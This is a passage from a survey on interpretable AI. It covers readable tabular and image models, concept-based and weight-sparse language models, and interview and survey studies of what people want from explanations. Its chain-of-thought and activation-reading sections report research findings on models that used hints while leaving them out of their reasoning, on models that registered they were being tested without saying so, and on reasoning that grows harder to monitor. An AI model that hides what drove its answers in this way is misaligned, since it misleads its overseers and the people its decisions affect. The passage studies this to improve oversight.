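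Billa and colleagues also measured how often similar cases had different outcomes, which is close to a measure of noise. In classification, neither this nor the other dataset properties were useful for choosing among readable models. A more direct test would compare the accuracy gap between readable models and black boxes on datasets with different amounts of noise. The overall TabArena ratings do not separate datasets by noise.

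Foundation models may do less well on noisy data. Cheng and colleagues removed artificial tables with unpredictable outcomes from TabAbax's training data, and they warn that the model could perform worse as a result on real tables where the inputs poorly predict the outcome. If so, a lender with very noisy data might gain less from such a model than its TabArena rating suggests.

### Readability that nobody tested

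All these studies measure accuracy carefully but largely assume readability. None asked loan officers, patients or anyone else to use a model and show that they understood it, as some other experiments have done. Kruschel and colleagues themselves examined the models' plots. Billa and colleagues argue that human judgements are subjective and hard to standardise across different kinds of model, so they count a linear model's non-zero weights or a tree's nodes instead. They limit ordinary decision trees to six questions in a row, but such a tree can still have 64 leaves.

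Some models classed as interpretable are readable only in a loose sense. Billa and colleagues, for example, count k-nearest neighbours as interpretable. It predicts an outcome from the most similar past cases. A loan officer could look up those cases, but the method has no weights or curves to show how much a missed payment matters.

The EBM in the TabArena table combines several EBMs, which may make it harder to interpret. Averaging their curves would produce another GAM. But if the combination averages their predicted probabilities, its log-odds are no longer a sum of one contribution per term, and a reader would have to consult every model in it. The EBM with default settings has a lower rating, 1,192.

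Accuracy also does not show whether a readable model has learned the right pattern. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that equally accurate GAMs can have different or even contradictory curves. GAMs that used only a few inputs could miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly. These models are the easiest to read, but their curves do not show what they have left out. Chang and colleagues considered tree-based GAMs, which include EBMs, the most trustworthy of those they tested.

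## Accuracy and explanation in image and language models

The models in the tabular comparisons start from columns that mean something to a loan officer or a doctor, but images start as pixel values. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a GAM trained on such photographs would have 150,528 curves, each showing how the brightness of one colour at one point changes the prediction. Mumuni and Mumuni point out that a single pixel gives a person no clue to the decision. The GAM would probably also predict badly, because moving a bird slightly to the left changes most of the numbers but not the species.

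A word's effect on the meaning of a sentence depends on the words around it. "The bank sued the applicant" and "the applicant sued the bank" contain the same words, so a GAM that adds up one contribution per word gives both the same score. Such a model may sort newsgroup posts by topic well enough, but it can't represent who did what to whom.

Neural networks learn their own features from pixels and words, layer by layer, and those features rarely match anything a person could name. Researchers who want interpretable image and language models therefore usually keep the network and constrain part of it.

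### Image models that predict concepts first

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. A network scores an image on a list of named concepts, such as "curved beak" or "red wing". A second model, often a linear one, then predicts the label from those scores alone, so a person can see which concepts led to the prediction and correct a wrong score.

The standard test is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, one online worker recorded which of 312 visual attributes were present. Koh and colleagues reduced these to 112 concepts and took a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same concept labels.

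Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, asked how much of these models' accuracy the concepts can account for. They trained classifiers on the workers' annotations alone, without the photographs, and compared them with two kinds of concept model. One was the ordinary concept bottleneck. The other was the concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score. They trained each kind once on the species-wide labels and once on the labels for individual photographs:

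| Predictor | Species accuracy, species-wide labels | Species accuracy, labels per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations only | – | 37.5% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 72.6% | 58.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 76.9% | 67.5% |

The 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, because the workers made mistakes and yes-or-no labels miss shades and degrees that a photograph shows. But the concept models are between 20 and 40 points more accurate, which is a lot to attribute to noisy labels.

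### Information hidden in the concept scores

Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information that the concepts' names do not express. Species-wide labels can lead to leakage because a network that recognises the species can get all 112 concepts right without using information from the beak or the wings. These labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs for only about 82% of image-concept pairs, yet both models predict them with about 95% accuracy. To do that, the models have to assign birds features that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

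Saralajew and colleagues then restricted their network to keep such information out of the concept scores. In one version, each concept had its own features, the network trained only on concepts, and each score could draw on the whole image. A linear model could recover the species from those scores 72% of the time. When each score could depend only on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, the figure fell to 43%, close to what the annotations support. Some of that drop occurred because the network also became worse at predicting the concepts (90% accuracy instead of 96%). Training the patch version on species as well raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 71%.

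Even when a score depends on one small patch of the image, it can be the wrong patch. With species-wide labels, the strongest evidence for body concepts lay near the body only 18% of the time, because the network mostly used the head, which identifies the species well. Labels for individual photographs raised this to 46%. In another test, the team blurred the part of the bird that a concept described. The predicted species changed in 19% of cases, but the concept embedding model's score for that concept fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a user reading the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

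Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If the "curved beak" score actually represents a species, a person who inspects the beak and changes the score gives the second model different information from what they intended. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections directly, but they showed that the scores often fail to respond to the evidence a person would check.

High accuracy therefore does not show that the concepts mean what their names suggest. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) shows mathematically that a long enough list of meaningless concepts can also support accurate predictions. Suppose a linear rule can separate the classes using d features of an image. If random weighted sums of those features replace the named concepts, the classes very probably remain separable once the number of sums is on the order of d.

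Concept embedding models were meant to reduce the loss of accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that they may be less interpretable than ordinary concept bottleneck models. The audit supports this. With labels for individual photographs, the embedding model's concept scores alone give 52% accuracy, 15 points below the full model, so each prediction depends partly on information outside the scores that a user sees.

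A leakage measure can miss a model that bypasses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the true concept does. A concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, an embedding model 0.098 and a variant called ECBM only 0.002. But ECBM's score is low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

Some leakage may be useful. If the list of concepts leaves out a marking that distinguishes two species, a model has to get that information another way. Sticking to the concepts then lowers accuracy partly because the list is too short, and a better list could reduce the loss.

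Prototype models instead explain their outputs by resemblance. The network compares parts of a new image with prototypes learned in training and adds up the similarities. In models of the ProtoPNet type, the explanation shows a patch of the photograph and the prototype it resembles. However, a deep network's feature at one location can depend on pixels far away, so the patch shown may not have produced the match. Saralajew and colleagues note that later versions encourage the network to keep features local but do not guarantee it. Restricting which pixels can affect each feature would guarantee it, but that restriction was the main cause of lost accuracy in their experiments.

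### Language models with readable weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts missing or following ones. Anyone with the model's weights can in principle trace every calculation, as with a linear model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why this doesn't work in practice. Networks represent more features than they have neurons, so one neuron contributes to several unrelated features. Even with a perfect list of features, the connections between them pass through a narrow shared channel, which creates connections that look meaningful but play no useful part in the model's behaviour.

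At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the tangle during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark, they deleted as much of the model as they could without pushing its error on the task above a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall error.

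The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Removing everything except such circuits left performance on the tasks intact, while removing only the circuits severely damaged it.

The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. The model tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause an error. Long lists did cause this error, both in the full sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence that the explanation is faithful, because the team predicted the error from the circuit before looking for it.

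Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues think better training methods and software could reduce this, but they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also needed about a day to understand each circuit by hand, and the circuits they studied were among the simplest. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

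### A language model built on concepts

The company Guide Labs took a less demanding approach with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with some 33,000 named concepts. They then placed a concept layer between the main network and the output. The score of each possible token is an exact sum:

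score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

The model learns the unnamed concepts on its own, and the remainder is whatever neither the named nor the unnamed concepts capture. Only the last step resembles a linear model. The sum shows how much a concept such as "contract law" contributed to a word, but the network that determined the concept's relevance is as opaque as any other.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 88% of the contributions to the output, measured by absolute size. That figure includes unnamed concepts, so it does not measure how much of a prediction a person could read in familiar terms. Up to 128 unnamed concepts can contribute at one position, compared with 32 named ones.

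On seven benchmarks, Steerling averaged 51.6%. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, scored between 48.2% and 67.3% and averaged 57.8%. After further training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five comparable models averaged 45.4%. These gaps do not show how much the concepts alone lower accuracy, because the models also differ in training data, amount of training and design.

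A cleaner test compared smaller models with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of computing power. Madsen and colleagues found a small difference in performance that stayed fixed as computing power increased. They acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling. The smallest models are therefore weak evidence of the layer's effect at full size. Steerling's error was also slightly higher than their best formula predicted from the smaller models (2.72 against 2.61).

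The team also tried removing the remainder so that every prediction had to pass through concepts, but the model lost so much capability that they restored it. Their design thus loses little capability partly because it lets the model keep some information that nobody can interpret.

### Whether stated reasoning names the cause

Most people who want an explanation from a language model ask it for one. Many models also write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. Both kinds of text are easy to read, but the model produces them the same way as any other text, and they may not describe the calculation behind the answer.

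Turpin and colleagues devised a test of this in 2023. They added features to prompts that pushed the model towards a particular answer, such as an expert's supposed opinion or worked examples in which the right answer always stood in the same position. The answers shifted, but the explanations did not mention the reason. Later experiments follow the same logic:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
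2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, Anthropic applied this test with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Anthropic also trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

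Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, giving 41,832 answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% of these cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), so the low rates of 2025 do not hold for all models. The rate was also higher for hints that appealed to a user's opinion (54%) than for those that appealed to consistency (36%).

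How much a user learns about a model's reasoning also depends on which part of the output they read. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' working but in only 28.6% of their final answers. A bank that showed applicants only the final answer would often leave out an influence that appeared in the working.

These percentages depend on who or what judges the text. Young applied three automatic classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little, although the gap between 40% and 90% is too large for this to explain.

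Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the test. They reproduced its pessimistic results on three small models, where at least 80% of the explanations left out the hint, but argued that an explanation can omit a cause and still describe part of the real process. To check this, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one.

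Zaman and Srivastava also asked for many answers to the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the explanations are more incomplete than false. But a chance of only 13% on each attempt would produce that result, and someone contesting a decision normally gets one explanation. Extra attempts made little difference for hints given as hidden data or visual marks.

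Distinguishing incomplete explanations from false ones is useful, but it does not excuse every failure. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier cases in which reasoning models used a hint but generated statements that they had not seen one. If a loan officer refuses an applicant because a colleague suggested it, a letter that discusses only missed payments omits the cause, even if the officer did consider the payments.

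It is less clear whether more capable models give less faithful explanations. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues removed the written reasoning and counted how often the answer changed. By this measure, faithfulness rose with size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions whether a result from one family of models applies more widely. Also, a model that can solve a question without written steps will keep its answer when those steps are removed, whether or not they were accurate. In Young's experiments, training method and model family predicted acknowledgement better than size did.

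### Reading internal activity

Researchers can examine the numbers inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break networks into understandable parts and describe how those parts together produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a shift towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained.

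One reason for Anthropic's shift is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These comparisons suggest that reasoning can become less readable as models become more capable, but they cover only a few models and do not show that one change causes the other.

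*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating a language model's internal activity into text using two copies of the model. One copy writes a description of a set of internal numbers, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description must carry information about the original numbers. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed signs that the model had registered that it was being tested in cases where its output did not mention this, and other methods supported these findings.

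A description can be false even when it allows accurate rebuilding. The two copies could come to use ordinary phrases as a private code, and the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, but a description of the activity at one point still does not explain how the model reached its answer. Simpler tools have similar problems. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading out the concepts present at a network's middle layers, mainly by discarding noisy data that had corrupted the results. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activity into text, but its team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

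### Measured costs and an untested assumption

To measure a trade-off between accuracy and readability, researchers need a readable model and an ordinary one trained with the same data and the same amount of computing power, and a test of how much a person can read. Gao and colleagues' work on weight-sparse models comes closest to this. When they removed more weights while keeping a model's total size fixed, its circuits became smaller and its predictions worse. Increasing the total size while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both. The trade-off therefore exists at a given size, but using a larger model, which requires more computing power, can partly overcome it.

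The amount of extra computing also depends on how much of the model has to be readable. Making individual connections readable took at least 100 times as much computing, while Steerling's concept layer needed far less but left the main network opaque. In image models, the loss of accuracy varies with the list of concepts, the labels and the size of the patches. None of these results shows how much extra computing or lost accuracy to expect from interpretable models in general.

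The broader claim that capable image and language models must be hard to explain still rests largely on the lack of a readable model that performs as well as the best black boxes. Suzuki and Wang's theorem supports the claim only for completely faithful explanations. Researchers working with tabular data were once misled by a similar lack, because CART made small trees look less accurate than they could be. Better training methods may show that readable networks can also be more accurate than they now seem. Gao and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that capable models perform complex tasks in ways no simple description can capture.

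## Interviews and surveys on what different people need

The earlier comparisons of accuracy and faithfulness leave out the people who receive an explanation. To find out what recipients want, researchers have interviewed people who build and use AI systems and surveyed larger groups about what they consider important.

### Five groups and three answers

Laato, Tiainen and colleagues (2022), in *How to explain AI systems to end users*, list five groups with a stake in explainable AI. In the loan example, each would have a different question:

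| Group | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The bank's data scientists | Why does the model do badly on some applicants? |
| Professional users | A loan officer | Should I follow this recommendation? |
| People subject to decisions | An applicant | Why did the bank refuse me, and what can I do about it? |
| Managers | The head of lending | Does the model serve the business, and what could go wrong? |
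| Regulators and auditors | A banking supervisor | Does the bank follow the rules and treat people fairly? |

The transparency standard P7001, from the engineering association IEEE, divides people differently. It has separate groups for bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025, *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*).

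Suppose the bank uses the boosted trees from the earlier example, which put the refused applicant's risk of default at 27%, above the bank's 20% threshold.

The applicant needs to know why the bank refused and what they can do next. The bank could say that the combination of missed payments and a short history led to the refusal. Without the missed payments the risk would have been 9%, and with a long history it would have been 14%. The applicant could therefore apply again when the history is longer.

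The loan officer needs to know how much to rely on the 27% figure. The bank could show that 28% of past borrowers with similar scores defaulted, and that the model treats missed payments as far more serious when the history is short. If the officer then finds that the payments were late because of another bank's error, the 9% risk is the relevant one.

The regulator has to judge how the bank treats all applicants, so an explanation of one refusal is of little use. The bank could report which loans it trained the model on and how often the model is wrong for different groups. If the model would have refused 10% of the men who repaid past loans but 14% of the women who did, the regulator could ask the bank to justify the difference.

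### Knowledge and goals instead of job titles

A person's job is only a rough guide to what they need. A data scientist who is refused a loan may understand boosted trees better than the loan officer, but still wants the same things as any other refused applicant. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes what people know separately from what they are trying to do.

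One framework divides knowledge into formal knowledge gained from study, instrumental knowledge gained from using tools, and personal knowledge gained from experience. Each kind can be about machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. A loan applicant may know nothing about credit scoring but know that a local employer pays partly in cash, so bank records understate its workers' incomes.

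Suresh and colleagues also list seven objectives:

- improving a model
- checking that it complies with rules
- deciding how to act on its output
- justifying an action to someone else
- finding out how it uses one's data
- learning about a subject
- contesting a decision

The same information can serve several needs. Evidence that a prediction is unreliable helps a loan officer decide whether to overrule it and helps an applicant contest it. Earlier surveys focused on computer science and left out the need to contest decisions and the need to find out about one's data. Suresh and colleagues added both after reading legal research.

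Some argue that an explanation of a loan decision is incomplete if it leaves out social causes. One example is redlining, the practice of denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods, which can affect the data a model learns from. SHAP and LIME cannot supply this information because they describe only how a model responds to its inputs.

The framework comes from existing literature, not from interviews. Suresh and colleagues tested it by using it to classify the people described in 58 papers on interpretability. The framework fitted these people consistently, but the test does not show that designers who use it produce better explanations.

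Interviews support the idea that roles are fluid. Winikoff and colleagues summarise a study in which Hoffman and colleagues interviewed a range of stakeholders, who often took the viewpoint of other roles. The stakeholders wanted general accounts of a system's limits as well as explanations of single cases, and found unusual cases especially informative. They also valued talking to the system's developers and to experts they trusted, which no explanation method provides.

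### The questions that designers hear

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, almost all of whom worked on different products. To prepare, the researchers worked out which questions existing explanation methods could answer, and added questions about a system's data, output and performance. This gave nine types:

| Type | Example for a loan |
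|---|---|
| Input | Which past loans did the model learn from? |
| Output | What does a risk of 27% mean for my decision? |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? |
| How | How does the model assess applicants in general? |
| Why | Why is this applicant's risk 27%? |
| Why not | Why is it not below 20%? |
| What if | What would the risk be with a higher income? |
| How to be that | What would have to change for the bank to approve the loan? |
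| How to still be this | How much could an approved applicant's income fall without changing the decision? |

This question bank and its variations contain more than 50 questions, according to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of research on users.

In each interview, the designer chose a product and listed what its users asked about the AI. The designer then discussed cards showing the question types and, if time allowed, ranked them by priority. Liao and colleagues collected 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine types. Another 22 were too specific to one product to be useful elsewhere. The remaining 24 included questions about how a system changes over time and what its terms mean.

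"Why" and "why not" questions came up for every product and often ranked highest. Users tended to ask them after a surprising result, to find out why the one they expected had not occurred. The designers found that existing tools explained this badly. One designer complained that LIME might give boot cut as the reason an item of clothing would not sell, without showing whether a skinny cut would do better.

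The answer to a "why" question can determine what a user does next. A designer of supply-chain software pointed out that a manager can do nothing about a delay caused by the weather, but might fix a smaller problem with a phone call. To help the manager decide, the explanation must be faithful to the model, and the factor the model relies on must be the real cause of the delay.

Counterfactual questions ranked low, and the designers could recall only three that users had asked. However, the sample focused on products for analysis and decision support, while Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals for people affected by decisions. Users may also not ask for a kind of explanation they have never seen.

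Questions about performance repeatedly ranked at the bottom, especially for users with no background in AI. The designers doubted that these users could interpret an accuracy figure, or that accuracy in tests would match what the users experienced. These findings are a reason to be careful about displaying accuracy figures, but they do not show that users do not care about accuracy.

All these answers come from designers at one company, speaking for their users. A follow-up project, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), instead interviewed nine doctors and research nurses about what they wanted to know about a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

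### Explanations that stay inside the company

Organisations that produce explanations do not necessarily show them to the people their decisions affect. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and the others described how their organisations used such tools.

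The data scientists hoped explanations would help them find faults in their models and notice when new data began to differ from the training data. They also expected explanations to help with customer complaints and internal audits.

Organisations that already used explanations usually gave them to engineers, who checked models before release. Of the eight example uses that Bhatt and colleagues list, five served engineers and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None served the people subject to the decisions. Even the counterfactuals in a system about access to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, went to engineers.

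One reason was that the explanations often conflicted with what experts in the field believed, partly because the models had picked up correlations with no causal basis. Such an explanation can help an engineer find a fault, but a bank may not want to send it to an applicant. Some explanations were too slow to compute, realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and some methods risked revealing private data. Organisations also lacked a clear way to decide what they wanted an explanation to achieve.

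Most organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they may not be typical. The interviews also date from 2019 or earlier, before language models were widely used. They still show that a better explanation method will not by itself get an explanation to the applicant.

*Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of people who build news recommendation systems, cites earlier work in which engineers also needed different explanations, depending on their backgrounds and tasks.

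### Needs that recur and needs that conflict

Laato and colleagues reviewed studies of end users, who by their definition include both professional users and people subject to decisions. They selected 25 studies with human participants from 808 records found in an October 2020 search and from the reference lists of relevant papers. They identified five goals for explanations: understanding (15 studies), trust (ten), transparency (seven), users' sense of control (three) and fairness (two). These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, so the low figure for fairness does not mean that few users care about it.

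Seven of the studies support fitting an explanation to its context, six recommend adapting it to the person, and five suggest giving explanations on request instead of all the time.

Other needs conflict. Medical professionals wanted detailed reasons and information about the training data, but long explanations overloaded some other users. Shortening an explanation could make it easier to understand but reduce people's confidence in it. Metaphors could help people understand how a system worked but also give them false ideas about it.

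People also disagree about explanations that point to similar past cases. In two of the studies, participants rated these the least fair, partly because they doubted that any two cases are really alike. They preferred explanations of how the output would change if the inputs changed. But one of the IBM designers reported that natural resource analysts valued similar cases because they already reasoned by analogy. A loan officer might find three similar borrowers who defaulted useful to see, while the applicant might object to being judged by what other people did.

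Explanations on request ease the conflict over length, since a doctor can open the details and a patient can ignore them. They do not resolve conflicts between openness and other interests. Access to the source data could expose personal information or help someone copy the model. The IBM designers also had to protect proprietary data and avoid legal risks, and one said doctors cared most about not having their work interrupted.

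### What users of generative AI find available

Studies of loan or medical models mostly concern one kind of decision, but people use the same chatbot for health questions, schoolwork and programming. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people about generative AI between October 2025 and April 2026. The sample consisted of 250 end users, 94 builders (developers and members of product teams) and 56 people who work on AI policy. Respondents rated how important 13 features were, including citations, confidence indicators, privacy information and independent audits, and said whether a tool they used provided each one.

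| | End users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance (0–100) | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average share who say a feature is available | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

A system card is a company's description of how an AI system works, what its limits are and how it performed in tests. A model card does the same for a single model. Only 32% of end users knew of model cards.

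Smith and colleagues subtract availability from importance and call the result a gap. It averages about 35 points for end users, 23 for policymakers and 19 for builders. The size of a gap is hard to interpret, because importance is a rating and availability is a percentage of people. If everyone rates a feature three out of five, it scores 50 for importance, and if half of them have it, the gap is zero even though the other half go without. Comparing the groups is more informative. They rate importance almost equally, so the differences in their gaps come from what they say is available.

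Smith and colleagues see this as a sign of power, since builders of AI systems also have the most influence over what information companies publish and in what form. Another possible reason is familiarity, since a builder is more likely than an end user to know where to look for the same privacy information. Among those who answered yes or no, 80% of builders said this information was available, compared with 66% of end users. Many others did not know, and Smith and colleagues left them out of the percentages. For independent audits, 121 of the 400 people did not know whether their tool had them.

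All three groups put accuracy and privacy first when asked what mattered most in using AI tools. They also reported large gaps for confidence indicators, information about training data, and the hidden instructions that guide a chatbot's answers.

The task also changed what people wanted. Participants chose the three features they found most useful, first for a low-stakes question and then for a more serious situation related to their role. The share of end users who chose a statement of the system's limits rose from 12% to 44% when the question concerned health. When builders had to choose between AI models, the share who picked at least one feature about oversight or documentation rose from 56% to 77%. This supports Suresh and colleagues' view that goals matter as well as roles.

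### What companies disclose

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index has used 100 indicators since 2023 to score companies on what they publish about their large AI models. Smith and colleagues report that the average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025. Companies revealed especially little about training data, including its copyright and licensing, and many did not give a model's size or architecture. An average can also fall when an index adds companies or changes its questions, so the drop alone does not show that every company became more secretive.

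Companies may withhold such details to protect their competitive position or avoid lawsuits, and some say that secrecy helps with safety or privacy. These obstacles are separate from the difficulty of explaining a neural network, because a company can list its data sources without understanding how the network uses them.

More disclosure would help researchers and regulators, but might not reach most users. A company could publish a thorough system card without informing the 71% of end users who have never heard of system cards. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend keeping these documents and also presenting their contents in forms that other people can find and understand.

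### Choosing between accuracy and explanation

People who want explanations may still be willing to give them up for something else. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in total in the United States and Britain. In the first three, participants rated how important it was to understand an AI's decisions in various uses, even if the AI performed accurately. Representative samples in both countries gave average ratings of about 3.7 out of 5. In the first study, the median rating was 5 for parole reviews and 2 for organising photographs. Ratings did not differ significantly between AIs that made the decision and AIs that only advised a person.

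The researchers then varied the stakes and the scarcity of what the AI was allocating, such as vaccines. High stakes raised the importance of an explanation by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised it by 0.49. People may want explanations when goods are scarce so they can check that the allocation is fair. Nussberger and colleagues describe a hospital where administrators were to receive Covid-19 vaccines before frontline staff. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula written by hand.

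In the last two studies, participants used a slider to choose between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. In the larger study, with 1,344 Americans, the average answer was on the accuracy side of the midpoint, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation. High stakes and scarcity moved people slightly further towards accuracy. People therefore wanted explanations most in the situations where they were most willing to give them up for accuracy, probably because both matter more when a decision is serious.

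Nobody would use an AI with no accuracy, so a position on this slider is hard to translate into a choice between real models. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of accuracy mentioned mistakes, which may have made accuracy more appealing.

### Two citizens' juries in England

In a citizens' jury, a small but varied group of people hears from experts and discusses an issue for several days before voting. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two five-day juries of 18 people each, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The organisers selected the 36 jurors from 451 applicants to resemble the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment.

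The jurors considered AI for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys with patients, selecting job candidates and making decisions in criminal justice. In each case they chose between three systems. An expert system gave full explanations but was less accurate than human experts. A random forest gave partial explanations and matched the experts. A deep learning system was more accurate than the experts but gave no explanation. They voted as follows:

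| Scenario | Full explanation, lowest accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors argued that accuracy would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. One juror cited evidence that stroke patients do not usually ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. Jurors in Coventry compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where the winner does not need to know the order in which the balls came up.

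The jurors who favoured explanations said that people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and that staff could use them to find and correct bias in the system. These reasons are stronger when someone can act on the explanation. A rejected job candidate can gain a qualification, but a patient can do little with an explanation of how a computer read a brain scan.

The seriousness of a decision does not explain the jurors' votes. A criminal justice decision can change someone's life, yet only eight of the 36 jurors chose the most accurate system. Nussberger and colleagues found that higher stakes led people to favour accuracy more, but they varied the stakes within each use, whereas the juries compared different kinds of decision. The jurors also had days to hear evidence, while the survey participants answered after reading brief descriptions.

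A refused loan is more like a rejected job application than a stroke, because the applicant may be able to act on the reasons. The jurors did not consider loans, but they might therefore have preferred a compromise for them. Even on recruitment, the two juries differed, with Manchester's jurors splitting evenly between the three systems and 14 of Coventry's 18 choosing the random forest.

The jurors compared systems that were worse than, equal to and better than human experts. The organisers chose these accuracy levels to make the choice clear, not to match real systems. A bank choosing between an EBM and XGBoost may face a much smaller difference, since the EBM's error on TabArena's classification datasets was about 2.5% higher. Someone who would give up an explanation for a much better stroke diagnosis might not do so for a slightly better estimate of credit risk.

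### Whether opacity puts people off

People often say that explanations would make them trust a system more. For *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews*, Alamoudi and Solaiman (2026) asked 60 people about a proposed tool that would summarise online reviews of doctors and hospitals. Asked directly, 82% agreed that explanations would increase trust. But when participants described in their own words what would make them use the tool, only 13% mentioned explanations or transparency, while 30% mentioned ease of use. Asked what would put them off, 30% mentioned inaccuracy, 28% complexity and 7% a lack of transparency.

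Participants may not have written down everything they wanted, so 13% probably understates the demand for explanations. The 82% may overstate it, since few people refuse a benefit that has no drawback for them. The sample was also unusual, with 95% holding a university degree and 70% reporting at least intermediate knowledge of AI. Even so, opacity seems to have been a smaller obstacle for this tool than errors or a confusing design.

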